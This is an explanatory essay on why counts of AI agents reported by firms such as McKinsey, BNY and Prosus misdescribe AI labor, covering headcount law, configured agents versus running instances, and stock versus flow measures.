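# Counting AI agents as workers, and why headcount misdescribes AI labor

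## What does a headcount tell outsiders about a firm?

Headcount is the number of people a firm employs on a given date. Investors, regulators and statisticians use it as a quick measure of a firm's size. Some firms now include AI agents in the count, meaning software systems that carry out work in several steps using instructions and tools. These agents are usually called "digital employees", and each firm decides for itself what qualifies as one.

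Market Realist's *McKinsey has 60,000 workers but here’s the twist* (2026) reports that the consultancy McKinsey had a workforce of 60,000 in January 2026, including 25,000 AI agents. IBTimes UK's *The 50/50 Future* lists the 25,000 agents alongside 40,000 people, for a total of 65,000. An outsider can use the count of people to estimate the wage bill, compare the firm with a rival, or ask how many left last year. It is much harder to say how she could use the count of agents. They may do a lot of work, but "one agent" does not name a fixed amount of anything, as "one person" roughly does.

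### Why a count of people works

In a headcount, someone who works 15 hours a week counts the same as someone who works 40. The full-time equivalent (FTE) corrects for this by measuring labor in units of one person working full time. If a firm has 80 people working full time at 40 hours a week and 40 people working 15 hours, its headcount is 120, but its FTE figure is 80 + 40 × 15/40, or 95.

Both figures depend on facts about people that usually go unstated. A person has one body and works roughly 2,000 hours a year (40 hours a week for 50 weeks). Most of the staff employed on 31 December will still be there in January, so a count on a single day is a fair guide to the months around it.

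An employee draws a wage, and the tax office, the bank and the employee all hold evidence of it, so a firm that overstated its headcount by half would contradict records it does not control. Each employee also normally has one set of permissions. A purchasing clerk, for example, may approve orders up to some limit, and a second clerk has her own limit. An auditor or a court can ask a clerk why she approved a payment, and she can answer from memory and bear the consequences of her answer.

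A firm's headcount puts an upper limit on the hours its employees can work. One hundred full-time employees can supply about 200,000 hours of labor a year. Overtime can raise that somewhat, but never above 876,000, because a year has only 8,760 hours. Headcount is still not a good measure of output, since it leaves out contractors and gives a surgeon the same weight as a receptionist.

### What "100 agents" could mean

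No ceiling of that sort follows from 100 agents, and to see why, it helps to separate several things that share the name.

A model is a trained AI system, stored as one set of numerical weights, that a firm can run many times at once. An instance is one running copy of a model with its own context (the text and data it is working from), and it may last seconds or weeks. An agent is a model set up with instructions and tools to carry out multi-step work. A configured agent is a saved version of that set-up, including its permissions, from which the firm can start any number of instances. A subagent is an instance that another agent starts to do part of its task. Models read and write in tokens, pieces of text that are often shorter than a word, and providers usually bill by the token.

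Suppose a firm rents one model and saves one configured agent for checking supplier invoices. On Monday 400 invoices arrive, and the firm's software starts an instance for each. In 30 cases the instance finds a disputed price and starts two subagents, one to read the contract and one to search old e-mails. All of them have finished by lunchtime. The firm has used one model, one configured agent and 460 instances. It could truthfully report one agent, 460 agents, or no agents if it counted only those running at lunchtime.

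Vendors' definitions do not establish how many AI instances a headcount represents. Cognizant, an IT services company, sells an "Agentic Employee", which its *Meet your next hire* (2026) defines as an agent with a specific role, such as financial analyst, a defined scope, and access to the systems it needs to act. This definition describes a post and its permissions, and either one instance or ten thousand could fill that post.

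Two firms that each have 100 configured agents can differ in total running time by a factor of nearly 300,000. One firm might start each agent once a day for five minutes, which adds up to about 3,000 hours a year. The other might keep an average of 1,000 instances of each agent running around the clock, which adds up to 876 million hours. Money and computing capacity limit what the second firm can run, but a reader cannot work out either from the number 100.

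### The laws that depend on headcount

Counts of human workers also depend on rules, and legislators have written several. The US Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires larger employers to give notice of plant closings and mass layoffs. The Congressional Research Service's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act* says they must give 60 calendar days' notice before job losses that affect 50 or more employees. Under the U.S. Code's *Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification*, the Act covers firms with 100 or more employees, excluding part-timers, or 100 or more employees who together work at least 4,000 hours a week, excluding overtime. The current regulations in the eCFR, the US government's online edition, keep the 60 days and the threshold of 100.

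The 4,000-hour test amounts to 40 hours a week for each of 100 people, or 208,000 hours over 52 weeks. Congress could easily convert between people and hours because the number of hours a person works each week hardly varies. The Act doesn't cover the firm with 120 staff under either test, because only 80 of them are full-time and together the staff work 3,800 hours a week.

The European Union uses staff numbers to decide which firms are small or medium-sized, a status that can bring lighter rules or extra support. The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 6 May 2003* (2003) sets the definition and counts staff in annual work units, each equal to one person working full time for a whole year. *Step 3*, a guide from the EU's chemicals agency (ECHA), tells firms to count part-time and seasonal staff as fractions and to include owner-managers who work regularly in the business.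 Counted this way, the 120 people again come to 95 units.

In Europe, a firm's size class depends on its finances as well as its staff numbers. *CIRD91400*, a page of the UK tax authority's manual on research tax relief, sets out the ceilings. A medium-sized firm has fewer than 250 staff and either turnover of no more than €50 million or a balance sheet total of no more than €43 million. A small firm has fewer than 50 staff and either turnover or a balance sheet total of no more than €10 million. A firm changes class only if it stays on the new side of a ceiling for two accounting periods in a row.

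US securities law has no threshold of this kind, but it does cover headcount. Regulation S-K, the disclosure rules for public companies, requires a company to describe its human capital resources, "including the number of persons employed", to the extent that this is material to understanding the business (Deloitte, *Subpart 229.100*). Before 2020, the number of employees was the only human capital disclosure required, according to Pearl Meyer, a pay consultancy. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) voted three to two on 26 August 2020 to widen the requirement, and companies must now also disclose any human capital measures they use in running the business, according to Gibson Dunn (2026), a law firm. The change took effect on 9 November 2020 (SEC, 2020).

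The commissioners split partly over whether outsiders should get figures they can compare. One commissioner, whom Pearl Meyer quotes, would have backed the rule had it required a few ordinary figures such as workforce expenses, turnover and the mix of part-time and full-time staff. Jay Clayton, then the chairman, thought fixed metrics would miss the differences between companies and preferred to let management choose. Clayton's side won, and the only number every company has to consider disclosing is still the number of persons it employs. AI agents are not persons employed, so a company that wants to publish an agent total has to do so elsewhere or under a separate label.

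The rule may change. Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Reforming Regulation S-K*, invited comments on the whole regulation until 13 April 2026, and Mondaq's *SEC Soliciting Comments on Potential Deregulation of Public Company Disclosures* named human capital disclosure as one possible target. The SEC's November proposal, *Executive Compensation Disclosure Reform* (2026), does not list the human capital item among those it would amend, but it would change which employees are counted when companies compare the chief executive's pay with that of the median employee. The National Law Review's *SEC Proposes Extensive Changes to Executive Compensation Disclosure Requirements* (2026) explains that the median would come from full-time US employees only.

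If all of the firm's staff are in the United States, it has 120 people under the human capital rule, 95 under the EU definition and 80 under the proposed pay comparison. These differences matter to lawyers, but they stay within a factor of 1.5. No rule counts one person as more than one, and most rules differ only in how much they discount part-timers, whereas agent counts have no comparable limit.

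### Few people, much AI

A threshold set in employees measures a firm's weight in the economy only while large firms need many people. Kobie (2026), in *AI let ServiceNow reduce headcount*, reported that ServiceNow, a business software company, had, for example, kept its headcount flat while its revenue grew, and that its chief executive, Bill McDermott, put the hires it had avoided at 6,000. That figure is management's estimate of how many more people the firm would otherwise have hired, and nobody outside the firm can check it. The headcount alone would show outsiders no change. If they also had the revenue, they would see revenue per employee rise, but that could come from AI, higher prices or more contractors.

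The AI developer Anthropic offers a more direct measurement. *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026) reports that the company studied its own staff and found that by August 2026, the agents its employees direct were working six hours for every hour the humans worked. At that ratio, an imaginary firm with 99 full-time employees would have 198,000 hours of human work a year and 1,188,000 hours of agent running time. Those agent hours are not equivalent to 594 extra full-time workers, because an hour of running time is not an hour of human work. In an interactive session, Dominguez adds, the agent is idle 80% of the time, waiting for a person. Still, the firm uses agents heavily, while its headcount is one employee short of the WARN threshold.

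Counting agents towards WARN's threshold of 100 would gain nothing, because the Act protects people who are about to lose their wages, and agents have none. A firm that shrinks from 400 people to 99 in one mass layoff must give notice, but it can then dismiss 60 more without owing notice under the Act, however much business it does. The Act also applies only when jobs end, so it doesn't cover hires that a firm never makes, such as ServiceNow's 6,000. Bills on job-impact reporting try to narrow this gap.

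The European definition works somewhat better because it also tests a firm's finances, but a firm needs to pass only one of the two money tests. A company with 40 staff, a turnover of €300 million and a balance sheet total of €35 million exceeds both financial limits for a small firm, but still counts as medium-sized because its balance sheet total is low enough. A firm that rents its AI by the token could plausibly have figures like these, because it pays for the AI's work as a running cost and doesn't own data centers that would add to its assets.

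### Robots are easier to count

At least one way of counting machines works tolerably well. Statisticians measure robot density, the number of industrial robots in operation for every 10,000 employees, usually across manufacturing. The International Federation of Robotics' *Roboterdichte* (2026) explains that the number of employees stands in for the size of the economy, which makes large and small countries comparable. The federation's *Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany* (2026) puts the 2025 world average at 152, with 1,066 in South Korea, 873 in Singapore and 469 in Germany.

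The numerator of this ratio is sound because each robot is a separate physical machine that an inspector could count. It works on one thing at a time and will still be there next month unless somebody scraps it. A firm has to buy and install each additional robot, whereas it can start another instance of a model in a moment for a few cents.

The denominator of robot density, the number of manufacturing employees, has caused more problems. The federation's *Global Robot Density in Factories Doubled in Seven Years* (2024) put the world average at 162 robots per 10,000 employees for 2023, but a later release put it at 132 for 2024, as Wiley Industry News reported in *Global robot density* (2026). China fell from third in the earlier release to 22nd in the later one, with a density of 166. The federation's *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* attributes that figure to updated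 Chinese labor market data. By the federation's count, China has around 2 million of the 5 million industrial robots that were in operation worldwide in 2025, so a revision to its number of factory workers, rather than a loss of robots, can probably account for most of the fall in the world average. A country with few manufacturing employees can also rank near the top with a modest stock of robots, as Singapore does.

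The count also doesn't capture what the robots can do. Rzeczpospolita's *Świat bije rekord robotyzacji. Polska przełamała niekorzystny trend* (2026) notes that new robots are far more productive than the old ones they replace, yet a twenty-year-old welding arm and its successor each count as one. This problem is worse for agent counts, because a firm can switch a configured agent to a stronger model overnight without changing the total. An inspector who doubts the total also can't check it by walking a factory floor, as they could with robots.

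## What do firms count when they report digital employees?

Outsiders cannot inspect a firm's agents, so they depend on the firm to explain how it counted them. The best-known totals come from McKinsey, the New York bank BNY, and Prosus, an international e-commerce group. BNY has explained its counting rule in some detail. Prosus has given a few examples, while McKinsey's chief announced a total without defining an agent.

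### McKinsey's 25,000 agents

Bob Sternfels, McKinsey's global managing partner, gave two different counts of the firm's AI agents in January 2026. Ignatius (2026), in *We Want to Make Ourselves Better*, quotes him as counting a workforce of 60,000, with 40,000 people and 20,000 agents, where there had been 3,000 agents a year and a half earlier. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *The typical American plan to study for 22 years and work for*, reported that he gave the numbers as 25,000 agents and 40,000 people at the CES trade show in Las Vegas. A company representative later confirmed the figure of 25,000 to Business Insider, according to IBTimes UK.

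The podcast version of the interview, HBR IdeaCast's *Where McKinsey—and Consulting—Go From Here* (2026), came out on 6 January, the same day as the CES talk. Sternfels probably recorded it some weeks earlier, so ordinary growth could explain the difference in agent counts. Growth from 3,000 agents to 20,000 in 18 months is about 11% a month, and at that pace 20,000 becomes 25,000 in roughly two months. Kent (2026), in *What can we learn about implementing digital agents in our organisations from*, quotes Sternfels as saying that he updates the total almost every month. Market Realist reports a workforce of 60,000 that includes 25,000 agents. This seems to combine the podcast's total with the CES figure for agents, and it would leave McKinsey with only 35,000 people.

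Sternfels did not define an agent in either account. Most of the clues to what he meant concern Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform. McKinsey describes Lilli's agents as tools for automating specific, time-consuming tasks. In a McKinsey podcast, the firm said that about 2,500 staff tested an early set and that the agent they used most was Tone of Voice, which rewrites any prose a consultant gives it. Other Lilli agents make slides and charts or do research, according to a Sternfels post quoted in Entrepreneur's *McKinsey Consultants Are Letting New Technology Take Over an Essential Part*. McKinsey also uses the word "agent" loosely when it writes for clients. Its *What is an AI agent* applies the term to personal assistants, automated workflows and "virtual workers".

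McKinsey is most likely counting configured agents rather than every instance it starts. IBTimes UK reports that McKinsey's agents produced 2.5 million charts in six months. If each instance made ten charts before it closed, the charts alone would have required 250,000 instances, ten times the reported total.

It is less clear whether the 2,500 people who use Tone of Voice share one agent or each have their own. TechCrunch's *McKinsey and General Catalyst execs say the era of ‘learn once, work* describes the agents as "personalized", so McKinsey may count one for each user. Under that rule, a firm's total grows whenever another employee gets access. At JPMorgan Chase, 230,000 employees use an internal chatbot, and the bank plans more autonomous versions for different job roles, according to HR Grapevine's *Digital employees*. If the bank gave each of them a personal version, it could report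 230,000 agents.

At CES, Sternfels also forecast that McKinsey would have as many agents as employees by the end of 2026. In the podcast, he expected to reach one agent per person in 18 months, which would be mid-2027, though he had once thought it would take until 2030. Both forecasts remain open as of early October 2026, and McKinsey does not appear to have published a newer total. To meet the CES forecast, McKinsey would need to add 15,000 agents in 12 months, after adding 17,000 in the 18 months that Sternfels described.

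McKinsey could also meet the target in a day by saving a personal AI assistant for each of its 40,000 people. If it misses the target, it may still be using AI more than it planned, with more people sharing fewer agents. Sternfels also told Ignatius that every employee would soon be "enabled by one or more agents". This differs from the target because a single agent that everyone uses would be enough.

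IBTimes UK reports that AI saved McKinsey 1.5 million hours in a year. Spread over 25,000 agents, that is 60 hours each, or a week and a half of full-time work. The firm had fewer agents for most of that year, but even an average of 10,000 would mean only 150 hours each, compared with 2,000 for a full-time employee. Some of the saving may also come from AI tools that McKinsey doesn't count as agents. Yet a workforce total of 65,000 counts each agent the same as a person.

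Outsiders probably learn more from what Sternfels said about people than from what he said about agents, because it is clear what a client-facing employee is. McKinsey increased its client-facing roles by 25% and cut jobs elsewhere, so its human headcount stayed near 40,000. Those figures cannot show how much of the shift AI caused.

### BNY's 140 digital employees

BNY reports far fewer agents than McKinsey. It had more than 100 digital employees in October 2025, according to Axios' *This Wall Street bank has over 100 "digital employees"*. Picker and Shah's *Digital Employees, AI Bootcamps* reported 134 in February 2026, and PYMNTS's *BNY’s AI Strategy Signals a New Era of Platform Banking* (2026) reported roughly 140 in April.

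Each digital employee can combine several agents. Robin Vince, BNY's chief executive, told reporters that the bank gives the bundle a login and an e-mail address so it can work in the bank's systems as a person would. Microsoft, one of BNY's suppliers, adds that each has an employee number in the corporate directory and a supervisor who assigns its tasks and reviews its output. BNY is counting identities in its own systems, and anyone with access to the directory could check the total.

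One of these identities corrects addresses on cross-border payments. It reads the address, uses a mapping service to find out whether "York" is in the United Kingdom, South Africa or Western Australia, checks the country code, and submits the corrected payment to a person for review. Microsoft reports that the check used to take five or six minutes and now takes less than 30 seconds. BNY deliberately gave the agent a narrow task because a misdirected payment can freeze a billion-dollar transfer.

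Several digital employees can do the same job. In mid-2025, BNY had dozens of them but only two designs, or "personas", according to HR Grapevine. One persona looked for weaknesses in computer code and the other checked payment instructions. The bank made several copies of each and confined every copy to one team, so none had broad access to the bank's information. HR Grapevine calls these copies instances, but they seem closer to configured agents, since each keeps its login and team from day to day.

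The total therefore depends partly on how BNY organizes its people. Suppose 30 teams each have their own copy of the payment persona. If the bank merges those teams into 15, it needs only 15 copies and could report 15 fewer digital employees, even though the remaining copies check just as many payments.

BNY's total also leaves out most of the agents in the bank. OpenAI (2025), another supplier, reported that 20,000 BNY employees were building agents on Eliza, the bank's internal AI platform. According to PYMNTS, more than half of the bank's 48,100 staff were doing so by April 2026. If each of them had finished one agent, the bank would have more than 24,000 staff-built agents.

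| What BNY could count in spring 2026 | Total |
|---|---|
| Digital employees | About 140 |
| AI tools in production across the bank, which may overlap with the digital employees | About 220 |
| Agents inside the digital employees, assuming five in each | 700 |
| Agents that staff build, assuming one per builder | Over 24,000 |
| Instances started in a year, assuming each digital employee starts one for each of 100 cases a day, 250 days a year | 3.5 million |

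BNY has reported the first two totals. The others rest on assumptions and could be several times higher or lower without contradicting anything the bank has published.

Some agents outside BNY's count of 140 digital employees do a lot of work. OpenAI describes a contract review assistant that cuts a legal review from four hours to one, across more than 3,000 agreements a year. If those figures are right, it saves about 9,000 hours a year. OpenAI lists it separately from the digital employees, which have their own identities and access controls, so BNY apparently doesn't include it in the 140.

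The number of digital employees also understates how quickly the bank was expanding its use of AI. It rose from 134 in February 2026 to about 140 in April. The number of AI tools in production rose by roughly three quarters, from just over 125 in December 2025 to about 220 in April 2026. Most of the expansion came from tools that the bank doesn't call digital employees.

BNY's human headcount fell over the same years, from about 53,400 in 2023 to 48,100. Picker and Shah report that when analysts asked about savings, Dermot McDonogh, the chief financial officer, said the decline was "not really anything to do with AI yet". If the 134 digital employees had accounted for the whole decline, each would have replaced about 40 people.

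The timing partly supports him, since the bank had only dozens of digital employees in mid-2025, and they can't have caused job losses before they existed. His denial isn't conclusive, because a bank has reasons to play down any link between AI and job cuts, and Picker and Shah note that people did some of the digital employees' tasks a year earlier. Comparing the two totals can't settle the question, because headcount also falls when a bank sells a business, moves work to contractors or hires less.

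All of these figures come from BNY, and several reached the public through companies that work with it. Microsoft and OpenAI sell it AI services. The research firm Forrester worked with the bank for months, and Forrester's *BNY Built Its Digital Workforce Backward* promotes the case study it published. Their descriptions of how the bank defines a digital employee agree, so they are probably reliable. Nobody appears to have audited the claims about time saved.

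### Prosus's 37,000 agents

Prosus reports more agents than McKinsey and BNY combined. Its chief executive, Fabricio Bloisi, told shareholders in February 2026 that the group had deployed 37,000 (Mawson, 2026, *Prosus deploys 37 000 AI agents in ‘AI-first’ pivot*). The group had launched its agent-building tools in March 2024 and had aimed for 30,000 agents by the end of 2025.

Euro Beinat, the group's head of AI, gave three examples of agents included in the total. More than 200 staff at iFood, a Prosus food delivery business, use one agent every day to prepare for meetings with restaurants, and Prosus credits it with the work of 40 full-time employees. Thousands of staff use a second agent to query data in ordinary language, and other agents use it too. Beinat is the only user of the third, which gathers news about AI for him every weekend.

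Prosus counts each of these as one agent. If 200 people use the restaurant agent once on each of 250 working days, it runs 50,000 times a year. Beinat's newsletter agent runs about 52 times a year. The restaurant agent would therefore run nearly 1,000 times as often, and this comparison leaves out how much work each run involves. The total of 37,000 doesn't show how many agents resemble the restaurant agent and how many resemble the newsletter agent.

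Outsiders also can't tell from the word "deployed" whether anyone still uses an agent. An employee might build one in an afternoon, try it twice and forget it. The forgotten agent can stay in the total until the firm removes it, whereas a person who stops coming to work is eventually taken off the payroll.

Prosus's total averages more than 50 new agents a day since it launched the tools. According to Microsoft, BNY maps sixteen steps of review boards, compliance checks and risk evaluations between an idea and a working agent. A firm that adds 50 agents a day is unlikely to examine each one as thoroughly. The gap between 140 and 37,000 may therefore reflect how hard it is to get an agent onto each firm's list more than how much AI each firm uses.

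### Agents per employee

Dividing the number of agents by the number of staff should make large and small firms comparable, as robot density does for countries. Microsoft proposes that managers track a "human-agent ratio" and look for the best balance. It sets no single target because it expects that balance to vary by task, process and industry.

The ratio of agents to humans has the same problems as the count of agents. Microsoft gives the example of Alex Farach, a researcher who uses three agents on one project: one collects new papers, one helps with statistics and one drafts summaries. His ratio is three to one. If he saved all three sets of instructions as a single agent, the ratio would be one to one, but he would get the same papers, statistics and summaries.

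Published totals are even worse for comparing firms. McKinsey reports 0.63 agents per employee and BNY 0.003, which makes McKinsey look more than 200 times as dependent on agents. If BNY added one agent for each of its 24,000 builders, it would have 0.5 per employee, and McKinsey's figure would be only about a quarter higher.

Kobie reports that Bill McDermott, ServiceNow's chief executive, expects the average Fortune 500 company to have 2.5 agents per employee within two years, and expected enterprises to have billions of agents within 13 months. At 2.5 per employee, even one billion agents would require 400 million employees, more than twice the US labor force. Both forecasts could come true if firms elsewhere adopt agents just as quickly, or if the billions include short-lived instances and the 2.5 does not. McDermott gave no definition that would show which he meant.

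McDermott also has a commercial interest in a high number, because he presents ServiceNow's software as a "control tower" for managing agents. His other figures seem to warrant caution too. Kobie points out that ServiceNow grew by fewer than 3,000 staff between 2024 and 2025, and that McDermott did not explain why it would otherwise have needed the 6,000 hires he says it avoided in one year.

| Firm | Date | Number | Counting rule | What the number leaves out |
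|---|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | January 2026 | 20,000, then 25,000 | No definition given; probably configured agents, perhaps one per user | How often staff use each agent and for what |
| BNY | October 2025, February 2026, April 2026 | Over 100, 134, about 140 | Bundles of agents with a login, a directory number and a supervisor | Staff-built agents, other AI tools and instances |
| Prosus | February 2026 | 37,000 | No definition given; includes agents with a single user | Number of users, and whether anyone still uses the agent |
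| ServiceNow, forecasting for the average Fortune 500 firm | 2026 | 2.5 per employee | No definition given | What one agent is and how much it does |
| Microsoft, proposing a metric | Undated | No fixed value | Agents relative to people, for a given task or team | How much of the task each agent does |

### Do more agents mean more value?

Soon after Sternfels announced McKinsey's total, competitors, including Steve Newman of the consultancy EY, objected that the number of agents does not measure value. A firm with a smaller total has an obvious motive to make this objection, but the examples from Prosus and BNY support it. One agent may serve one person or thousands, and BNY's contract assistant saves thousands of hours even though BNY does not count it as a digital employee.

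McKinsey's own advice to clients supports the same conclusion. Its *One year of agentic AI*, which reviews more than 50 projects in which the firm had built agents, lists as one lesson, "It's not about the agent; it's about the workflow." In July 2026, half a year after Sternfels had added agents to the workforce, McKinsey partner Julie Goran still treated it as an open question whether agents belong on the organization chart and how to measure their capacity alongside people's (Infobae's *Los gerentes deberán coordinar a personas y agentes en la nueva estructura*, 2026).

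Some analysts would also dispute that the totals consist of agents. Forrester calls most current deployments "agentish at best", meaning a language model with some instructions and a few tools. It reserves the stronger description for systems that work autonomously, as it believes BNY's do. A text rewriter such as Tone of Voice would probably fail that test. Applying it at McKinsey and Prosus might remove most of the agents from both totals, though neither firm has published enough detail to tell.

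A defender of agent counts could reply that changes in the count are informative even if its size isn't. *McKinsey challenges graduates to master AI tools as it shifts hiring hunt* (Angelo, 2026) described the firm's rise from 3,000 agents to 20,000 as growth of more than 500%. If McKinsey used the same counting rule throughout, its staff must have created or received many more agents, which is some evidence of adoption.

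Even if a firm counts agents the same way every time, the trend is easy to change. According to OpenAI, the number of agents that BNY staff were building rose by 46% after a month of daily seven-minute training sessions. The value of their work probably rose by much less. A bonus for every new agent would presumably raise the total further, and staff could collect it by splitting one agent into three.

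Surveys avoid some of this by asking whether firms are scaling agents instead of how many they have. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) found that 40% of respondents from organizations with annual revenue above $1 billion said they were scaling AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Among smaller organizations, the share stayed at 22%. Respondents still decide for themselves what "scaling" and "agent" mean, but a firm gives the same answer whether it sets up the same work as 100 agents or 10,000, so the result depends less on how agents are counted.

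### What a list of agents is good for

BNY has a practical reason to count its digital employees. Its total of 140 is the length of a list that lets the bank trace and suspend each one. If the one that corrects payment addresses starts entering the wrong country, the bank can find its login, suspend it and call its supervisor, and investigators can read what it did. Michael Demissie, BNY's head of applied AI, told Forrester that the bank can audit every action a digital employee performs and that it logs the rationale.

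Such a list also helps a firm limit damage in advance. Because BNY confines each copy to one team, an attacker who took over one login would not reach the whole bank's data. HR Grapevine quotes Derek Waldron, JPMorgan Chase's chief analytics officer, as saying that how much access to give an agent is an open question, which his bank might have to decide case by case. McDermott argues that companies need a kill switch for agents that break the rules, and to use one, a firm must know which agents it has.

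BNY's supervisors also use the list to manage quality. They watch a dashboard that shows how much each digital employee processes, how long it takes, which transactions it misses and how often reviewers approve its output. The team once noticed that reviewers kept sending back correct answers because they were used to the old way of working, and dealt with the problem. The bank is also setting up a "Digital Employee Agency" to decide whether a job calls for an agent, a contractor or an employee, and to retire agents when better versions arrive. The dashboard is far more useful than the list for judging how much work the agents do.

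Counting large and small agents equally makes sense for security. Beinat's newsletter agent contributes almost nothing to Prosus's output, but if it can read his e-mail, an attacker could exploit it just like a busier one. For the same reason, a security list should include the agents that BNY leaves out of its 140. OpenAI reports that staff build their agents inside Eliza, where the bank applies standard permissions and lets certain teams share an agent with up to ten colleagues. BNY therefore probably has records of these agents too, and a complete inventory would include tens of thousands.

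None of this requires a firm to call an agent an employee, and the label has caused trouble. In July 2024 Lattice, a company that sells human resources software, announced that it would give "digital workers" employee records, with managers, goals and access to systems. Critics objected to treating software like staff, and Lattice dropped the plan within days. About a year later, BNY gave its agents much the same things. Waldron sees the idea of AI staff as a way to help managers understand tools that differ from both people and traditional software. BNY could keep the same logins, supervisors and logs in a register of software accounts, and its investigators would have the same information.

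## How many agents are there when one model runs many copies?

BNY can count its digital employees by their logins, but any number of instances can share one login. Instances are hard to count because of how a model runs.

### One set of weights, many instances

A language model writes one token at a time. The computer passes the text so far through the model's weights, gets a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and starts again. None of this changes the weights, so the same weights can process another customer's text at the same time.

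Each conversation needs some working data of its own. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, explain that for each token the model computes pairs of vectors, called keys and values, and caches them for later tokens to use. Their example is Llama 3 70B, which has 70 billion weights, 80 layers, 8 attention heads per layer and 128 numbers per vector. Each token therefore adds 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 163,840 numbers to the cache. At two bytes per number, the cache for a 10,000-token conversation takes up about 3.3 gigabytes, while the weights take up 140. A server that already holds the weights needs only about 3.3 more gigabytes for each additional conversation of that length.

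The number of instances can't be inferred from the number of machines, because one chip can work on several conversations in parallel and a single conversation can spread across several chips. The provider may send one message in a conversation to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas. The new server usually doesn't receive the old cache, because moving it takes too many resources. Instead, it rebuilds the cache by running the stored text through the same weights, and the result is almost identical.

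The model keeps no record of a call after it ends, a property that Perrier and Bennett (2025) call statelessness in *Position*. The software around the model stores the conversation, along with any notes and files the agent has made, and sends what is relevant with the next call. Perrier and Bennett point out that giving an agent a "memory" doesn't change this, since it only adds text to the model's input.

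Suppose an agent checks an invoice on Friday, asks a manager about a price, and gets her answer on Monday. Over the weekend, the agent exists only as stored text, and no chip runs it. On Monday, a different server reads the text and continues the work. The firm could count one instance that lasted four days or two that lasted a few minutes each, and on Sunday it could count one or none, because nothing about how the model runs makes any of these counts more correct than the others.

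### How an agent starts and ends a subagent

Agents often divide up large tasks. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes agents that split a goal into smaller ones and either pursue those themselves or delegate them to subagents, which make and carry out their own plans.

To delegate, the agent writes a request that the surrounding software recognizes, with instructions for the subtask. The software opens a new context with those instructions and starts calling either the same model or a cheaper one on it. When this subagent has written its answer, the software copies the answer into the first agent's context and ends the subagent by making no more calls for it. The firm may keep the subagent's log or delete it.

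Developers decide how much a new instance starts with. Arbel and colleagues mention copying only the weights, the weights and the standing instructions, or the entire conversation so far. The last option produces two instances with the same history, and either could pass for the original.

Arbel and colleagues cite Kimi K2.5, a model whose developer says it can direct up to 100 subagents on one complex task.

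### 42 agents or 50,000

Suppose a firm rents one model and has saved three configured agents, which handle supplier invoices, customer e-mails and delivery complaints. Together they complete 10,000 tasks a day, and each task takes 6 minutes. A session here means everything the firm's software does on one task, from opening it to giving the final answer.

| What the firm could count | One instance per task | Five subagents per task |
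|---|---|---|
| Models | 1 | 1 |
| Configured agents | 3 | 3 |
| Credentials, with one login for each configured agent | 3 | 3 |
| Sessions | 10,000 a day | 10,000 a day |
| Subagent runs | None | 50,000 a day |
| Agents running at once, on average | About 42 | About 42 |

By Little's law, the average number of copies running at once equals the rate at which tasks arrive multiplied by how long each one lasts. If 10,000 tasks arrive a day and each lasts 6 minutes, they take 60,000 minutes of running time. A day has 1,440 minutes, so an average of 41.7 copies are running at once. This average is the same however unevenly the tasks arrive.

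Now suppose the firm splits each task among five subagents that take 1.2 minutes each. It starts 50,000 runs a day instead of 10,000, but they still take 60,000 minutes in total (50,000 × 1.2), so about 42 are still running at once. If the firm counted each run as a worker, it could report a fivefold increase in its AI workforce while checking the same invoices and answering the same e-mails as before.

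This assumes that ordinary software hands out the five parts. If an agent hands them out and waits for the results, that agent is open too. When the five subagents work in parallel, it waits 1.2 minutes, which raises the average number of open agents by about 8, to 50. When they work one after another, it waits 6 minutes and the average doubles to 83. The firm would have to decide whether an agent that is only waiting counts as running.

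The number of credentials also depends on how the firm assigns them. BNY gives each team's copy of a persona its own login. Under that rule, a firm with 20 teams could have 60 credentials for three configured agents.

### Stock, flow and peak

Economists call the amount of something at one moment a stock, and the amount that arrives over a period a flow. Headcount is a stock, and hires per year are a flow. Little's law applies to people too, so a firm that hires 25 people a year and keeps each for four years employs 100 on average.

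Each AI agent in the example runs for only six minutes. The firm starts 3.65 million a year, but only about 42 are running at any moment, roughly one in 88,000 of the year's total. The firm could correctly report either the flow, 3.65 million agents last year, or the stock, 42 agents now, so a figure is useless unless it is labeled as one or the other.

The peak, meaning the highest number of agents running at once, depends mostly on timing. If the tasks arrive evenly over an eight-hour working day, about 125 agents run at once during the day and none at night. If the firm holds its tasks and starts them all at midnight, 10,000 agents run for six minutes. If five subagents split each task and work in parallel, 50,000 run for 1.2 minutes. The average over 24 hours is about 42 in every case. An engineer needs to know the peak to make sure the provider can handle it, but an investor can learn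 more from it about scheduling than about the amount of work.

Even when tasks arrive at random around the clock, the number of agents running at once varies. Its standard deviation is then the square root of the average, or about 6.5, so most counts would fall between 29 and 55 agents. A firm that counted at a high point could report nearly twice as many agents as one that counted at a low point.

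The average number of agents running at once also falls when the model gets faster. If the provider doubles the model's speed, each task takes 3 minutes and the average drops to 21, though the firm still completes 10,000 tasks. The firm's bill may not change, because it pays by the token.

Slow human responses have the opposite effect. If the firm's agents spent 80% of their time waiting for people, as Dominguez reported of interactive sessions at Anthropic, each 6-minute task would stay open for 30 minutes. The firm would then have 208 agents open at once, with 42 of them working. Hiring more staff to answer the agents' questions would shorten the waits and so reduce the reported number of agents.

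### Anthropic's 30,000 agents

In September 2026, Anthropic published a count of the agents it runs at once. CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that in August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on the company's main internal platform at any one time. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives the number as over 30,000 for the whole company. The platform and company-wide counts would differ if staff also run agents elsewhere, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* calls the platform Anthropic's "most-used", which suggests there is at least one other.

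The count of 30,000 agents running at once is better than the totals from McKinsey and Prosus because it leaves out agents that nobody uses any more. But it doesn't show how many agents worked for Anthropic in August, because that depends on how long each run lasted. The company would have started 7.2 million runs a day, or about 223 million over the month, if the average run lasted six minutes, but only 30,000 if every run lasted the whole month.

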